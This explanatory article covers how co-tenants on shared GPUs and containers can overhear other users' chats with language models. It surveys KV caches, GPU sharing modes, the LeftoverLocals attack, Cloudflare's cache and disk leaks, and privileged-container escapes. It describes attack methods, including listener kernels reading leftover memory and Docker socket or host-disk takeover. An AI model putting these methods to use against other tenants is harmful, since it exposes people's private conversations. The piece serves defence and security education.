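# Eavesdropping on language model conversations between users of shared GPUs and containers

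## How users come to share a GPU, and what a neighbour might overhear

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It does nearly all its arithmetic on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many thousands of simple calculations at once. Most people who chat with a model do not own the GPU it runs on. They send their messages to a company that runs the model in a data centre, often on machines rented from a cloud provider. Those messages pass through memory, caches and schedulers that also serve other people.

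Eavesdropping here means that one customer of a shared machine learns something about what another is saying to a model. A tenant is a customer or user whose data should stay hidden from others on the same infrastructure. Tenants are co-resident when their work runs on the same physical machine or GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centres serve language models, lists two dangers of sharing memory and cached state between tenants. Prompts can leak outright, or someone can snoop through side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing, that let an outsider infer a victim's activity.

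Providers accept these dangers because an idle GPU is expensive. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single application often cannot fill a modern GPU. Kubernetes, which many data centres use to assign work to machines, adds to the waste because it allocates GPUs only in whole numbers. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, a job that needs a fraction of a GPU therefore gets all of it unless the administrator turns on some form of sharing.

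### The path of a message

This section follows one chat message to a model that runs on vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine with unusually full documentation. Other engines differ in detail but handle messages in much the same way.

The message is encrypted when it leaves the user's device. The provider's gateway or the engine's own web server decrypts it, and from then on it is readable text in host memory, the main memory used by the machine's CPU. If the operator logs requests, for debugging or to detect abuse, a readable copy also goes to disk, where it may remain after every other trace of the conversation is gone.

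vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the work that follows among several processes. An API server receives the request and tokenizes it: it cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers look opaque but hide nothing, since the vocabulary of an open model is public and the lookup works in both directions. The API server sends them to the engine core, a process that keeps the queue and decides which requests the GPU handles next. A worker process, one for each GPU, runs the model itself. A model spread over four GPUs thus needs six processes, and each of them holds some part of a live conversation in host memory.

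The worker copies the token numbers into GPU memory over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its add-on cards. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues worked with an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, a 50 MB "L2" cache that serves the whole chip, and 132 compute units called streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has a little fast storage of its own, including local memory, a scratchpad for one group of threads (NVIDIA confusingly calls it shared memory).

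In the next stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, or in a few large chunks if the prompt is long. In every layer, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to take that token into account when processing later ones. The engine keeps these lists in GPU memory as the KV cache. Intermediate results pass through registers and local memory and stay there until something overwrites them, which is how LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several manufacturers' GPUs, exposed fragments of other people's conversations.

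At the end of prefill, the engine picks the first token of the reply and decode begins. Each further pass takes in only the newest token, reads the model's weights and the KV cache, and produces the next token. Noor and colleagues explain that arithmetic speed limits prefill while memory speed limits decode, so the two phases load the hardware differently. An outsider who can tell the phases apart can estimate the length of the prompt from how long prefill takes, and the length of the answer from how long decode takes.

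The new token numbers go back to host memory, the engine turns them into text, and the API server streams the text to the user over the encrypted connection. When the request finishes, the engine returns its portion of the KV cache to a pool of free blocks without erasing it, as Gordic describes in *Inside vLLM*. A freed block stays valid until the engine needs the space, so that a later request that begins with the same tokens can skip part of its prefill. This reuse is called prefix caching, and vLLM turns it on by default. How long a finished conversation stays in the cache depends on how busy the server is.

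Some large deployments run prefill on one machine and decode on another, so the KV cache also crosses the network between them. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all traffic between machines in such a deployment, including the KV cache, is insecure by default, and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

### How much of a conversation the GPU holds

The size of the KV cache follows from the shape of the model:

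KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, and the head dimension is the number of values in each key. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per value, it needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for every token. An English token is about four characters long, so the GPU holds roughly 30,000 times as many bytes as the text.

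A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up exactly one gibibyte of cache. vLLM allots the space in blocks of 16 tokens, each taking 2 MiB across all layers. If the engine may use 80% of an 80 GB GPU and the model's weights take 16 GB of that, the remaining 48 GB can hold about 366,000 tokens, or about 120 conversations of 3,000 tokens. The number is slightly lower in practice because the engine also needs working space. For larger models and very long documents, Noor and colleagues put the cache at tens of gigabytes for a single session.

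None of this is text, and someone who copied part of a KV cache would see only numbers, but the numbers are not encrypted. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, a key in the first layer depends only on the token and its position. Anyone with the same model could in principle compute that key for every token in the vocabulary and find the one that matches. If the model is open, anyone who can read the KV cache could therefore recover the conversation, so its privacy depends on who can reach the memory.

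### What each form of sharing separates

Containers and virtual machines are the two usual ways to divide a computer between tenants. A container is a set of processes with its own view of files, network and devices, but it uses the same operating system kernel as everything else on the host. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor separates it from its neighbours. Containers start faster and cost less, but one flaw in the shared kernel, or in the GPU driver inside it, can expose every container on the host. An attacker who takes over a VM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The operator can also undo a container's separation by starting it with the "privileged" setting, which grants it nearly all the host's device access and administrator powers.

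Sharing the GPU is a further choice. In the most common form, which needs no special GPU feature, many users send requests to one serving engine, and a single process holds all their conversations. Gordic describes how vLLM joins the sequences of all current requests into one long "super sequence" for each pass, using position numbers and masks so that each sequence attends only to its own tokens. The separation between users therefore depends on the engine's bookkeeping, because the GPU runs all their requests as one program.

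By default, programs on the same GPU share it through time-slicing. Each program runs in its own context, the GPU's counterpart to a process, and the contexts take turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that only one context is active during each slice and that it has the whole GPU for that time.

Suppliers disagree about what time-slicing protects. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", a replica being one share of the GPU. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also says that memory and compute are not isolated. Google Cloud says the same mechanism isolates address spaces in software, and Pavlidakis and colleagues agree that a program in one context cannot access memory that belongs to another. They probably mean different things by isolation. Time-slicing reserves no memory for anyone,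 so one tenant can use up all the card's memory, and Google too notes that it enforces no memory limit. But a program cannot simply read its neighbour's memory by address, which is what matters for eavesdropping, so the warnings from NVIDIA and AWS should not be read as reports of a direct leak. Google's assurance does not cover leaks through timing or through data that a program leaves in memory when it releases it.

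NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on the GPU at the same time instead of in turns. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* says each client program has a fully isolated address space. Clients still share much else. GPU kernels (programs that run on the GPU) from different clients may run on the same multiprocessor, and a fatal fault in one client forces all clients on that GPU to exit. By default, MPS accepts programs from only one operating-system user. A multi-user mode lifts that restriction "while dropping isolation between users", in NVIDIA's words.

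*Guardian* concludes that MPS suits only cooperating applications, and *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls it unsuitable for multi-user sharing because errors spread. Yet *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) describes it as the preferred mechanism for running several language models on one GPU. Both views can be right, because a provider that runs its own models together is effectively a single cooperating user, and the people chatting with those models never run GPU code themselves. Sharing through MPS becomes risky once customers run their own programs.

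Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the hardware of one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each has its own multiprocessors and its own path through the memory system, with separate cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. The instances still share PCIe, and tenants who use it heavily can slow one another down, according to *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025). The partitions also leak some timing information. MIG has been held back for language models mostly by inconvenience. *Energy-Aware Scheduling* cites its coarse divisions, small memories and reconfiguration overhead. An 80 GB card cut in seven leaves about 10 GB per instance, less than the 16 GB of weights in the example above. A MIG instance can also have more than one occupant, since Google Cloud recommends adding time-slicing or MPS inside each instance to raise utilization further.

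Virtual GPUs let VMs share a GPU in the same ways. The hypervisor gives each VM what looks like its own GPU, with a fixed amount of memory reserved until the virtual GPU is destroyed. The VMs may take turns on the multiprocessors or each have their own MIG instance, and NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory in both cases. On two of NVIDIA's Blackwell server cards, VMs can also take turns within one MIG instance.

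The simplest arrangement is passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives one VM a whole GPU. No other tenant uses that GPU at the same time, but others use it before and after. The host's processor, main memory and other GPUs may still serve other tenants.

| Form of sharing | What each party has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| One engine, many users | A place in the engine's bookkeeping | Process, GPU memory, KV cache pool |
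| Time-slicing | Address space; the whole GPU during its slice | Memory capacity, caches, scheduler |
| MPS | Address space | Multiprocessors, caches, memory capacity, fatal faults |
| MIG | Multiprocessors, cache banks, memory | PCIe, the rest of the host |
| Virtual GPU | Operating system kernel, reserved GPU memory | Multiprocessors in turns, unless backed by its own MIG instance; the host |
| Passthrough to one VM | Operating system kernel, whole GPU | The host; the GPU's earlier and later users |

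### Where an eavesdropper may stand

What an attacker can learn depends first on where the attack starts. Five positions cover the published work, from the weakest to the strongest.

- An API user of the same engine can send prompts, read the answers and time them. This takes an account and nothing more. By default vLLM lets all requests share cached prefixes, so even this user has a signal to measure.
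- An unprivileged process or container on the same GPU can run GPU kernels of its own, request memory and time its own work. It normally lacks NVIDIA's profiler, which reports hardware activity in detail but, as Gu and colleagues note, usually requires privileged access.
- A tenant on another partition, or on another GPU in the same host, also runs code of its own choosing, but has less in common with the victim: PCIe, the processor and its caches, and whatever the partition fails to divide.
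- A holder of root on the host has the administrator's account and can read the memory of ordinary processes, the KV cache and the logs. An outsider may get there from a container, either because the operator made it privileged or through a container escape, which means gaining control of the host from inside. Root inside a VM is a much smaller prize, since it governs only that VM.
- The operator owns or manages the machine and needs no break-in. There may be two operators, the company that runs the model and the cloud that rents it the hardware, and a user who trusts one has not necessarily considered the other. Confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption and isolation to keep data in use hidden even from whoever runs the machine, aims at this position.

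### Three grades of eavesdropping

The word "leak" covers very different losses. In the most serious kind, an attacker recovers all or part of a prompt or reply. Confirming a guess about the text belongs in the same category, because an attacker who can test guesses easily may be able to work out a prompt piece by piece.

Leaking the length or topic of a conversation is less serious than leaking its text. Gu and colleagues ran an attacker in one MIG instance and a language model in another. The attacker estimated how long prefill and decode lasted, and from those durations inferred the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply. The counts gave some indication of the task's subject, though the attacker never saw any of the text. That would be tolerable for most chats, but it might not be for someone whose mere interest in a subject is sensitive.

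Identifying the model does the least harm to the person chatting. It can still matter to a company that keeps its choice of model secret, and an attacker who knows the model knows which vocabulary and timings to expect. Kim and colleagues found that an unprivileged program could identify which of 20 neural networks its neighbour was training on the same GPU, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false identifications) of about 94%. Those networks were being trained on images, so the result shows that time-slicing reveals the kind of work in progress, but not whether it reveals a conversation.

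What a neighbour can overhear is only loosely related to the neighbour's position. Reading memory usually reveals text, and timing usually reveals lengths or a model's name, but timing has also revealed text through the prompt cache shared by users of one engine and through the host processor's caches.

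## Reading data left behind in GPU memory

An operating system normally fills a program's old memory with zeros before it lets another program use it. Some GPUs do not do this, so a program can read data left on the chip by the program that ran just before it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that this data can be enough to follow someone else's chat with a language model. Sorensen and Khlaaf did the work at the security firm Trail of Bits, which announced the flaw in January 2024. Security databases list it as CVE-2023-4969.

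Sorensen and Khlaaf summarize earlier academic work that found NVIDIA's GPUs leaked data between processes through several kinds of memory, including local memory, and even across virtual machines. Other researchers recovered parts of images that a neighbouring program was drawing. The NVIDIA studies did not consider machine learning, but Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect they are part of the reason NVIDIA's GPUs did not have the 2024 flaw.

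### Why the memory was not cleared

Local memory is small, usually between 16 and 64 KB for each compute unit. A GPU kernel uses it to hold copies of values that it is likely to read many times. The GPU assigns the kernel some local memory at launch, and the programming frameworks don't specify what happens to the contents after the kernel finishes. A correct program always writes to local memory before reading from it, so leftover data doesn't affect it. Clearing that data would take time without benefiting the program.

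Sorensen and Khlaaf also attribute the problem to the history of GPUs, which began as graphics chips, where speed mattered most and security flaws seldom had serious consequences. Manufacturers changed their designs often and documented them in little detail. The researchers knew of no common standard for how a GPU should treat sensitive data and no general test for simple leaks. However, the specification of Vulkan, a framework for programming GPUs from many manufacturers, forbids implementations from breaking the operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Trail of Bits' public announcement, concludes that several platforms clearly violated this rule.

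The flaw also depends on how GPUs schedule kernels. They generally run one GPU kernel to completion before starting the next, even when the two belong to different users. If nothing clears local memory in between, the second kernel can read the data the first one left there. Separate address spaces don't prevent this, because the attacker's kernel reads only the local memory that the GPU has assigned to it.

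### The writer and the listener

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested for the flaw with two small programs. The "writer" repeatedly fills all of local memory with a marker value, such as 123. The "listener" repeatedly launches a GPU kernel that writes nothing to local memory and copies its contents into the GPU's main memory, where the listener can inspect them. If the listener reliably finds the marker, the GPU is leaking data.

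The attacker only needs to be able to run ordinary GPU programs while the victim is using the same GPU. The usual frameworks for writing these programs, OpenCL, Vulkan and Apple's Metal, typically require no special privileges, and the code that reads the leftover data can be shorter than ten lines. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw the leak on multi-user Linux servers, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers.

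The result for containers matters most for shared servers. When two containers share a GPU, both send work to the same compute units, and the container software does not clear local memory between them. The attack therefore needs neither a privileged container nor a container escape.

A victim would probably never notice the attack, because the GPU neither checks for nor logs reads of uninitialized memory, even though they break the rules of the programming language. The listener can also run constantly with almost no visible effect on performance.

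### From leftover numbers to a chat reply

For the attack on a chat, Sorensen and Khlaaf used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer graphics card. The victim ran WizardLM 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. The size of the leak follows from the card's design:

84 compute units × 64 KB = about 5.5 MB for each GPU kernel

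33 layers × 5.5 MB = about 181 MB for each query

The second line counts one full load of local memory for every layer of the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf give the total as the leak "for each LLM query", but it covers only a single pass through the model. The model makes another pass for every further token of its reply, so the listener has many more chances to read leaked data during a long answer.

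The attacker first identifies the model. GPUs usually multiply large matrices in tiles, small blocks that fit into local memory. At each layer, about half of the data the listener picks up is model weights, and the other half is the data passing through the layer. Over 33 layers, the listener collects about 80 MB of weights. That is less than 2% of a model this size, but Sorensen and Khlaaf consider it ample for recognizing a model whose weights anyone can download. They assume this matching is straightforward and do not demonstrate it.

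Once the attacker has its own copy of the model, it needs only one small piece of data for each token. The last layer of a language model takes a list of numbers that sums up the text so far and multiplies it by a large matrix of weights. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the engine uses to pick the next token. In this model the matrix takes up about 128 MB, far too much to steal through local memory, but the attacker already has it. The list takes up only about 4 KB. An efficient routine keeps the whole list in local memory because it reuses the list for every row of the matrix.

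The attacker therefore waits for 4 KB of decimal numbers with zeros on either side. In the tests, this pattern nearly always came from the last layer. The attacker then does the final multiplication with its own copy of the model to get the token, and repeats this for each new token, following the reply as the model produces it.

The recovered text contains errors. If the GPU runs the listener twice in a row, the same token appears twice. If the listener runs too late, a token is missing. If it mistakes other data for the last layer, it prints junk. Sometimes the wrong word is close in meaning to the right one. In the published example, the attacker's text had "Facebook" instead of another company's name. Sorensen and Khlaaf attribute this to a slightly damaged copy of the numbers. A model that chooses at random among likely tokens could cause similar errors, since the attacker recovers the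 tokens' scores but not which token the model chose. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the result as highly faithful to the original but give no error rate.

### Limits of the demonstration

Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced the routine that llama.cpp used for multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers. The original kept only partial results in local memory, so the complete input to the last layer never appeared there. Their replacement follows standard advice for fast GPU code. They say that a more complicated calculation would have worked on the original routine, but they did not carry it out. They therefore showed that a well-optimized engine on this card exposes its replies, but did not show that every copy of llama.cpp did so in 2024.

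The attack also needs an open model. A company that serves a model with secret weights would still leak the input to the last layer, but an outsider could not easily turn it into words. The demonstration recovered the model's replies but did not directly recover the user's prompts, although a reply often reveals much of the question.

It is also unclear whether the attack would work on a busy server that batches requests, because the experiment tested only one person chatting with one model. An engine such as vLLM processes many users' tokens in the same pass, so the last layer receives many inputs at once, and local memory may no longer hold any of them as one recognizable block. Sorensen and Khlaaf expected the attack to work on many other models, but they noted that the 4 KB pattern would probably need adjusting for each model and GPU.

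On phones, the researchers could not run a listener in the background while another app was in use. The attack worked only with both apps side by side on the screen or with quick switching between them. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the GPU, initializes local memory before use, so a listener running in it read only zeros, even on GPUs that leaked data through other frameworks.

### Which GPUs leaked and what their makers did

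Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC, a body that coordinates such disclosures, in September 2023, and gave manufacturers 125 days to test and fix their products. The table shows the outcome, with the status of each manufacturer except AMD as of January 2024.

| Manufacturer | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two Radeon cards and one integrated GPU | Optional protective mode, released later |
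| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad no longer leaked, but the MacBook Air did |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two Android phones | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the phone tested; Google found leaks on other devices | Fix for its customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak on a GeForce RTX 4070 | Confirmed that its devices were unaffected |
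| Arm | Some non-zero values, but never the marker | Said the values did not come from other processes |
| Intel | No leak on one small desktop computer | No reply |

Apple confirmed its fixes only three days before publication and did not tell Trail of Bits which older devices had received patches. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm chips in a ChromeOS update on the day of the announcement.

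AMD took the longest to address the flaw, and its response matters most for servers. Its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that keeps processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. A related AMD bulletin on leftover register values, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, describes what appears to be the same mode. The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down a GPU that several processes would otherwise use at once, with a greater slowdown the more processes there are. An operator who shares a GPU to keep it busy therefore has a reason to leave the mode off, and a tenant has to ask whether it is on.

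The mode also reached customers slowly. AMD began releasing it in driver updates in May 2024. That month, Keshri added a note to *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), an entry in the bug tracker of the software company Red Hat, that AMD aimed to release its host driver in July. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Lenovo update for AMD Graphics driver* (2025), the computer maker Lenovo addressed the flaw with an update in May 2025, sixteen months after its disclosure.

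AMD later reported a leak in global memory too, the large memory that all of a GPU's compute units share. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* covers CVE-2024-36353, a flaw in its Linux drivers that could let a malicious process read what another had left there. AMD rated its severity medium, like that of LeftoverLocals, and fixed it in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. This leak could be more serious for a language model because global memory holds the KV cache of whole conversations, while local memory holds a few megabytes for a moment.

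### Why a separate clean-up step fails

The obvious fix is to clear local memory whenever a GPU kernel finishes, but how the driver does this matters. Before the disclosure, Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs by launching a second GPU kernel that only overwrote the leftover data.

GPU kernels wait in a queue, and another user's kernel can run after the victim's but before the one that clears the memory. A listener that launches kernels constantly will sometimes have one run at that point, and it can then read everything the victim's kernel left behind before the driver erases it. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the computation and the clearing must form one indivisible step, and they recommend building this into the driver or another low layer. NVIDIA and Intel appear to clear local memory between GPU kernels already, which suggests that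 the overhead is acceptable.

Users can also protect themselves by changing every GPU kernel that uses local memory so that it overwrites its data with zeros before it ends. This prevents the leak because the GPU normally switches users only between kernels. It is hard in practice, since most of a language model's GPU code is deep inside optimized libraries, and a compiler may delete the clearing instructions because nothing later in the program reads the zeros. Few tools can check whether this has happened. For most users, the realistic choice is not to share an affected GPU.

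### The large clouds

Sorensen and Khlaaf thought that customers of big providers such as AWS and Azure were probably safe. These providers seldom let customers share a GPU, and where they do, they can use virtual GPUs, which the researchers describe as physically dividing the hardware. But Sorensen and Khlaaf said they had no conclusive evidence, because outsiders can see so little of how these systems work.

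The caution was justified, because many virtual GPUs take turns on the same compute units. Each VM reuses the local memory of the one before it, and only clearing that memory protects the data left there. AMD's bulletin on register leaks lists a separate fix, dated June 2025, for leaks between VMs on the Instinct MI210, a data-centre card. This shows that a VM boundary alone was not enough to prevent leaks on that card. The bulletin concerns registers and names no cloud provider, so it doesn't prove that any customer of a large cloud was exposed. The LeftoverLocals tests used only consumer cards, so what is known about data-centre GPUs comes largely from their manufacturers.

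### Leftover conversations in a commercial service

Clearing memory between programs does not protect users who share one serving engine, because the engine reuses its KV cache space without erasing it. In 2026 this arrangement exposed KV cache data across requests on Workers AI, a service that runs open models for customers of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the failure to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source serving engine.

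Between August 27 and September 9, 155 replies from the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare Workers AI contained data from other customers' requests. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's report at length, the service accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory pool for prefill had room for only 681,280. Every affected reply was to a prompt longer than 681,280 tokens.

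According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), Cloudflare ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs and sent the KV cache from one to the other. SGLang rejected an overlong prompt but replaced it with a one-token placeholder. A later check tested only whether the request had finished, so the rejected request continued to the decode stage. Prefill had written only one page of cache, but decode read all the pages reserved for the full prompt. The other pages still held the keys and values of earlier users' requests.

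Someone who stole a KV cache would normally have to reconstruct the text from it. In this case, the model processed the leftover pages as part of its prompt and generated a fluent reply based on them. The customer received this reply with a success code. An attacker would have needed only an ordinary account with permission to send prompts, but could not have controlled whose data came back. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug.

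Cloudflare knew before launch that the pool was too small, but expected SGLang to reject overlong prompts with an error. Its tests checked status codes and the speed and streaming of the output, but not whether the answers made sense. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as garbage output. Cloudflare recognized it as a leak only after a report on September 8 from Gadi Evron, a security researcher at the firm Knostic. The company reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident and took the model offline that day until it had a fix. Its public status page mentioned only "increased errors", and the full account followed almost seven weeks later. Digital Matters and KIberblick both note that that account does not say whether Cloudflare notified the affected customers.

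SGLang's developers looked further and found related faults. If a request stops early while prefill is still sending data, the late data can be written to cache space that now belongs to someone else. According to KIberblick, the fault affected default settings from early 2025, but only in installations that split prefill and decode between servers.

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill pool to about twice the maximum prompt length, and SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. SGLang also offers a checksum that lets the decode server verify the cache it receives, but the option is off by default because of its overhead. These measures make the engine much less likely to read the wrong page, but they don't erase old pages between requests, so a wrong read could still return old data.

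### The same mistake on disk

A month before that report, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that leftover disk data had leaked in another product, Containers, which runs customers' programs on servers shared by many accounts. The leak also affected Sandboxes, a service built on Containers for running untrusted code, including code written by AI agents. As in the earlier case, a shared resource passed from one customer to another without being wiped, though this flaw did not involve GPUs.

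According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), the servers allocated disk space in 64 KB blocks. When a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back to a shared pool. The software normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare's configuration skipped that step. A new container that wrote only 4 KB to a block could then read what the previous customer had left in the other 60 KB.

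Oren Yomtov of the security firm Accomplish reported the flaw on September 4. The firm's researchers had found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts on Cloudflare's live service, and on machines across four continents, so the flaw did expose customer data. The recovered blocks included complete databases, and the researchers also list browser profiles and files of credentials. They say their scripts reported only counts and format checks, not the contents, and Cloudflare says the researchers later deleted the data. No one can therefore tell whether it included conversations with a model. It may have, since programs that use language models often store chat histories in this kind of database.

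An attacker using the flaw could not choose a victim or access a container that was still running. Turning wiping back on stopped the reported method, but old data remained on the disks of running containers and in stored image files that new containers could inherit. Cloudflare also had to retire those disks and clear out the stored image files, which it finished doing on September 19.

Cloudflare searched its records of disk activity and found only the researchers' tests and its own. The Hacker News notes that the company did not say how far back those records go or when it introduced the unsafe setting. The search is good evidence that nobody else used this method during the period the records cover, but it cannot rule out earlier use.

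## What a privileged container can see

The operator of a privileged container deliberately turns off most of its isolation, often to get some piece of hardware working. Whoever controls the container can then take over the host, without needing an overlooked fault like those that caused the leaks at Cloudflare. That person may be a tenant, or an outsider who has broken into a program running in the container.

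### What isolates an ordinary container

The processes in a container run on the host like any others. Docker, the best-known program for running containers, isolates them with several Linux features, each of which restricts something different.

Namespaces give each container its own process list, file system and network interfaces, so a program in one container cannot see the programs in another. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. Docker notes that these limits do not protect one container's data from another, but control groups also include the rules for which hardware a container may open.

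Capabilities divide the powers of root into separate permissions. The default user in a Docker container is root, but with far fewer of these permissions than root on the host. Docker's *Running containers* lists 14 capabilities that a container gets by default and 27 that it does not. The 27 include SYS_PTRACE, which lets a program inspect other running programs; SYS_MODULE, which lets it load code into the operating system kernel; and SYS_ADMIN, which grants a broad group of administrative powers such as mounting disks.

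A filter called seccomp restricts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system kernel. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, including those for reading another process's memory and joining another namespace. Many of the blocked calls also require a capability that Docker withholds, so an attacker would have to get past both restrictions. The filter also keeps containers from using buggy parts of the kernel. For example, Docker now uses it to block the kernel's cryptographic interface because of a 2026 flaw that let programs in a container gain extra privileges. On many systems, a Linux security module (AppArmor or SELinux) also restricts what a container may access.

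### What the privileged setting removes

According to Docker's *container run* reference, the privileged setting gives a container every capability and access to every device on the host. It turns off the system call filter, the AppArmor profile and the SELinux label. It also lets the container write to the parts of the file system that manage hardware settings and control groups. Docker warns that a privileged container is "not a securely sandboxed process" and can get a root shell on the host.

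The privileged setting leaves namespaces in place. HackTricks' *Docker --privileged*, a page in a handbook for security testers, points out that a privileged container still sees only its own processes and network. It can therefore look well isolated from the inside. But namespaces only hide the host, and a privileged container can get around them by mounting the host's disk and changing a program that the host runs as root. That program then runs outside the container's namespaces.

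### From the host to a conversation

The disk is the easiest place to find text. It holds any prompt logs the operator keeps, the chat histories applications save, and usually whatever programs in other containers have printed. Disk encryption does not protect this text on a running host, because the host has already unlocked the disk.

An attacker who has taken over the host can also read the memory of ordinary processes, including the serving engine, and so find conversations that nobody logged.

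Root on the host can record any network traffic that passes through it unencrypted. For example, a gateway may decrypt users' messages and forward them to the engine without encrypting them again. Encrypting that connection would prevent the recording, but the text would still be readable in the memory of the processes at both ends.

A privileged container can also open every GPU. Separate address spaces still protect the KV cache unless the container can load code into the operating system kernel. It could then alter the driver, which manages all GPU memory. An attacker would rarely need to do this, because the same conversations are available as text in host memory.

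Access to the host can also expose conversations on other machines. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at the security firm Wiz, reached the host's file system at two AI cloud services through a flaw in NVIDIA's container software. A privileged container could have read the same files without exploiting a flaw. At Replicate, which runs models that customers upload, they found the password to a central database that queued work for many models. Users' prompts and the replies of both private and public models passed through this database, and an attacker could have read or altered them. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the researchers found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' secrets. They reported the problems, and the companies worked with them on fixes.

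### Two containers on one server

Suppose a server has two GPUs and two containers. Container A runs a chat service on GPU 0. It receives prompts unencrypted from a gateway on the same host and logs them to the host's disk. Container B belongs to another tenant and uses GPU 1. The table shows what B can learn about A if Docker's other settings are at their defaults and the operator has assigned the GPUs correctly.

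| What belongs to A | B as an ordinary container | B as a privileged container |
|---|---|---|
| Process list, including the model's name | Hidden | Hidden at first; visible once B takes over the host |
| Current prompts and replies in host memory | Unreadable | Readable once B takes over the host |
| Logged prompts and saved chats | Unreadable | Readable once B mounts the host's disk |
| Messages from the gateway | Normally out of reach | Readable once B takes over the host |
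| GPU 0 | Device rules block it | B can run programs on it immediately |
| KV cache on GPU 0 | Unreadable | Readable only if B tampers with the driver or with A's processes |
| Performance counters of GPU 0 | Unavailable | Available |

Even an ordinary B could recover text with the LeftoverLocals attack if both containers used the same unpatched AMD GPU. Many timing attacks need no special privilege either. A container escape also starts from an ordinary container, but it gives the attacker the access in the right-hand column.

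Taking away B's privilege therefore blocks the direct routes to complete conversations, but not the side channels.

### The same power under other names

An operator can grant much of this access without using the privileged setting, so checking only for that setting will miss it.

Docker can place a container in the host's process namespace, which is useful for debugging. The container can then see every process on the machine and usually read the command that started each one. For a serving engine, this command often includes the model's name. To read the processes' memory, including any prompts in it, the container normally also needs the SYS_PTRACE capability. SYS_PTRACE is much less dangerous on its own, because a container can only inspect processes that it can see. Docker's default system call filter does not prevent a container with both kinds of access from reading prompts, because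 Docker adjusts the filter to fit the capabilities the operator adds.

A container in the host's network namespace can record unencrypted messages between a gateway and an engine without any added capabilities. It shares the host's network interfaces, and NET_RAW, one of Docker's 14 default capabilities, lets a program handle raw network packets. The container can also connect to services that accept connections only from the host itself. Operators sometimes leave these services without a password.

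NET_RAW carries some risk even in a container with its own network interface. Docker compares the containers on one host to machines plugged into the same Ethernet switch. A container that can forge packets may be able to redirect other containers' traffic to itself. Operators can prevent this by removing NET_RAW and putting each tenant on a separate network.

The Docker socket is a special file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon, the background service that starts containers and normally runs as root. Build systems and monitoring tools often have this socket mounted inside their containers. Anyone who controls such a container can use the socket to start another one in privileged mode, with the host's whole disk attached. Mounting the socket as read-only does not prevent this, since the daemon still accepts commands sent through it.

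Docker can also share any directory on the host with a container, and Docker warns that this doesn't limit what the container can do there. The danger depends on which directory is shared. A folder of model weights reveals little about anyone's chats, but a log folder may reveal all of them. Sharing the root directory effectively gives the container control of the host.

SYS_ADMIN comes closest to the full privileged setting. It lets a container mount file systems and, on a GPU server, use the performance counters. It also removes one of the barriers to joining other namespaces. Device rules still apply, so SYS_ADMIN alone does not give access to the host's disk, but operators often add devices along with it.

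### Which GPUs a container can use

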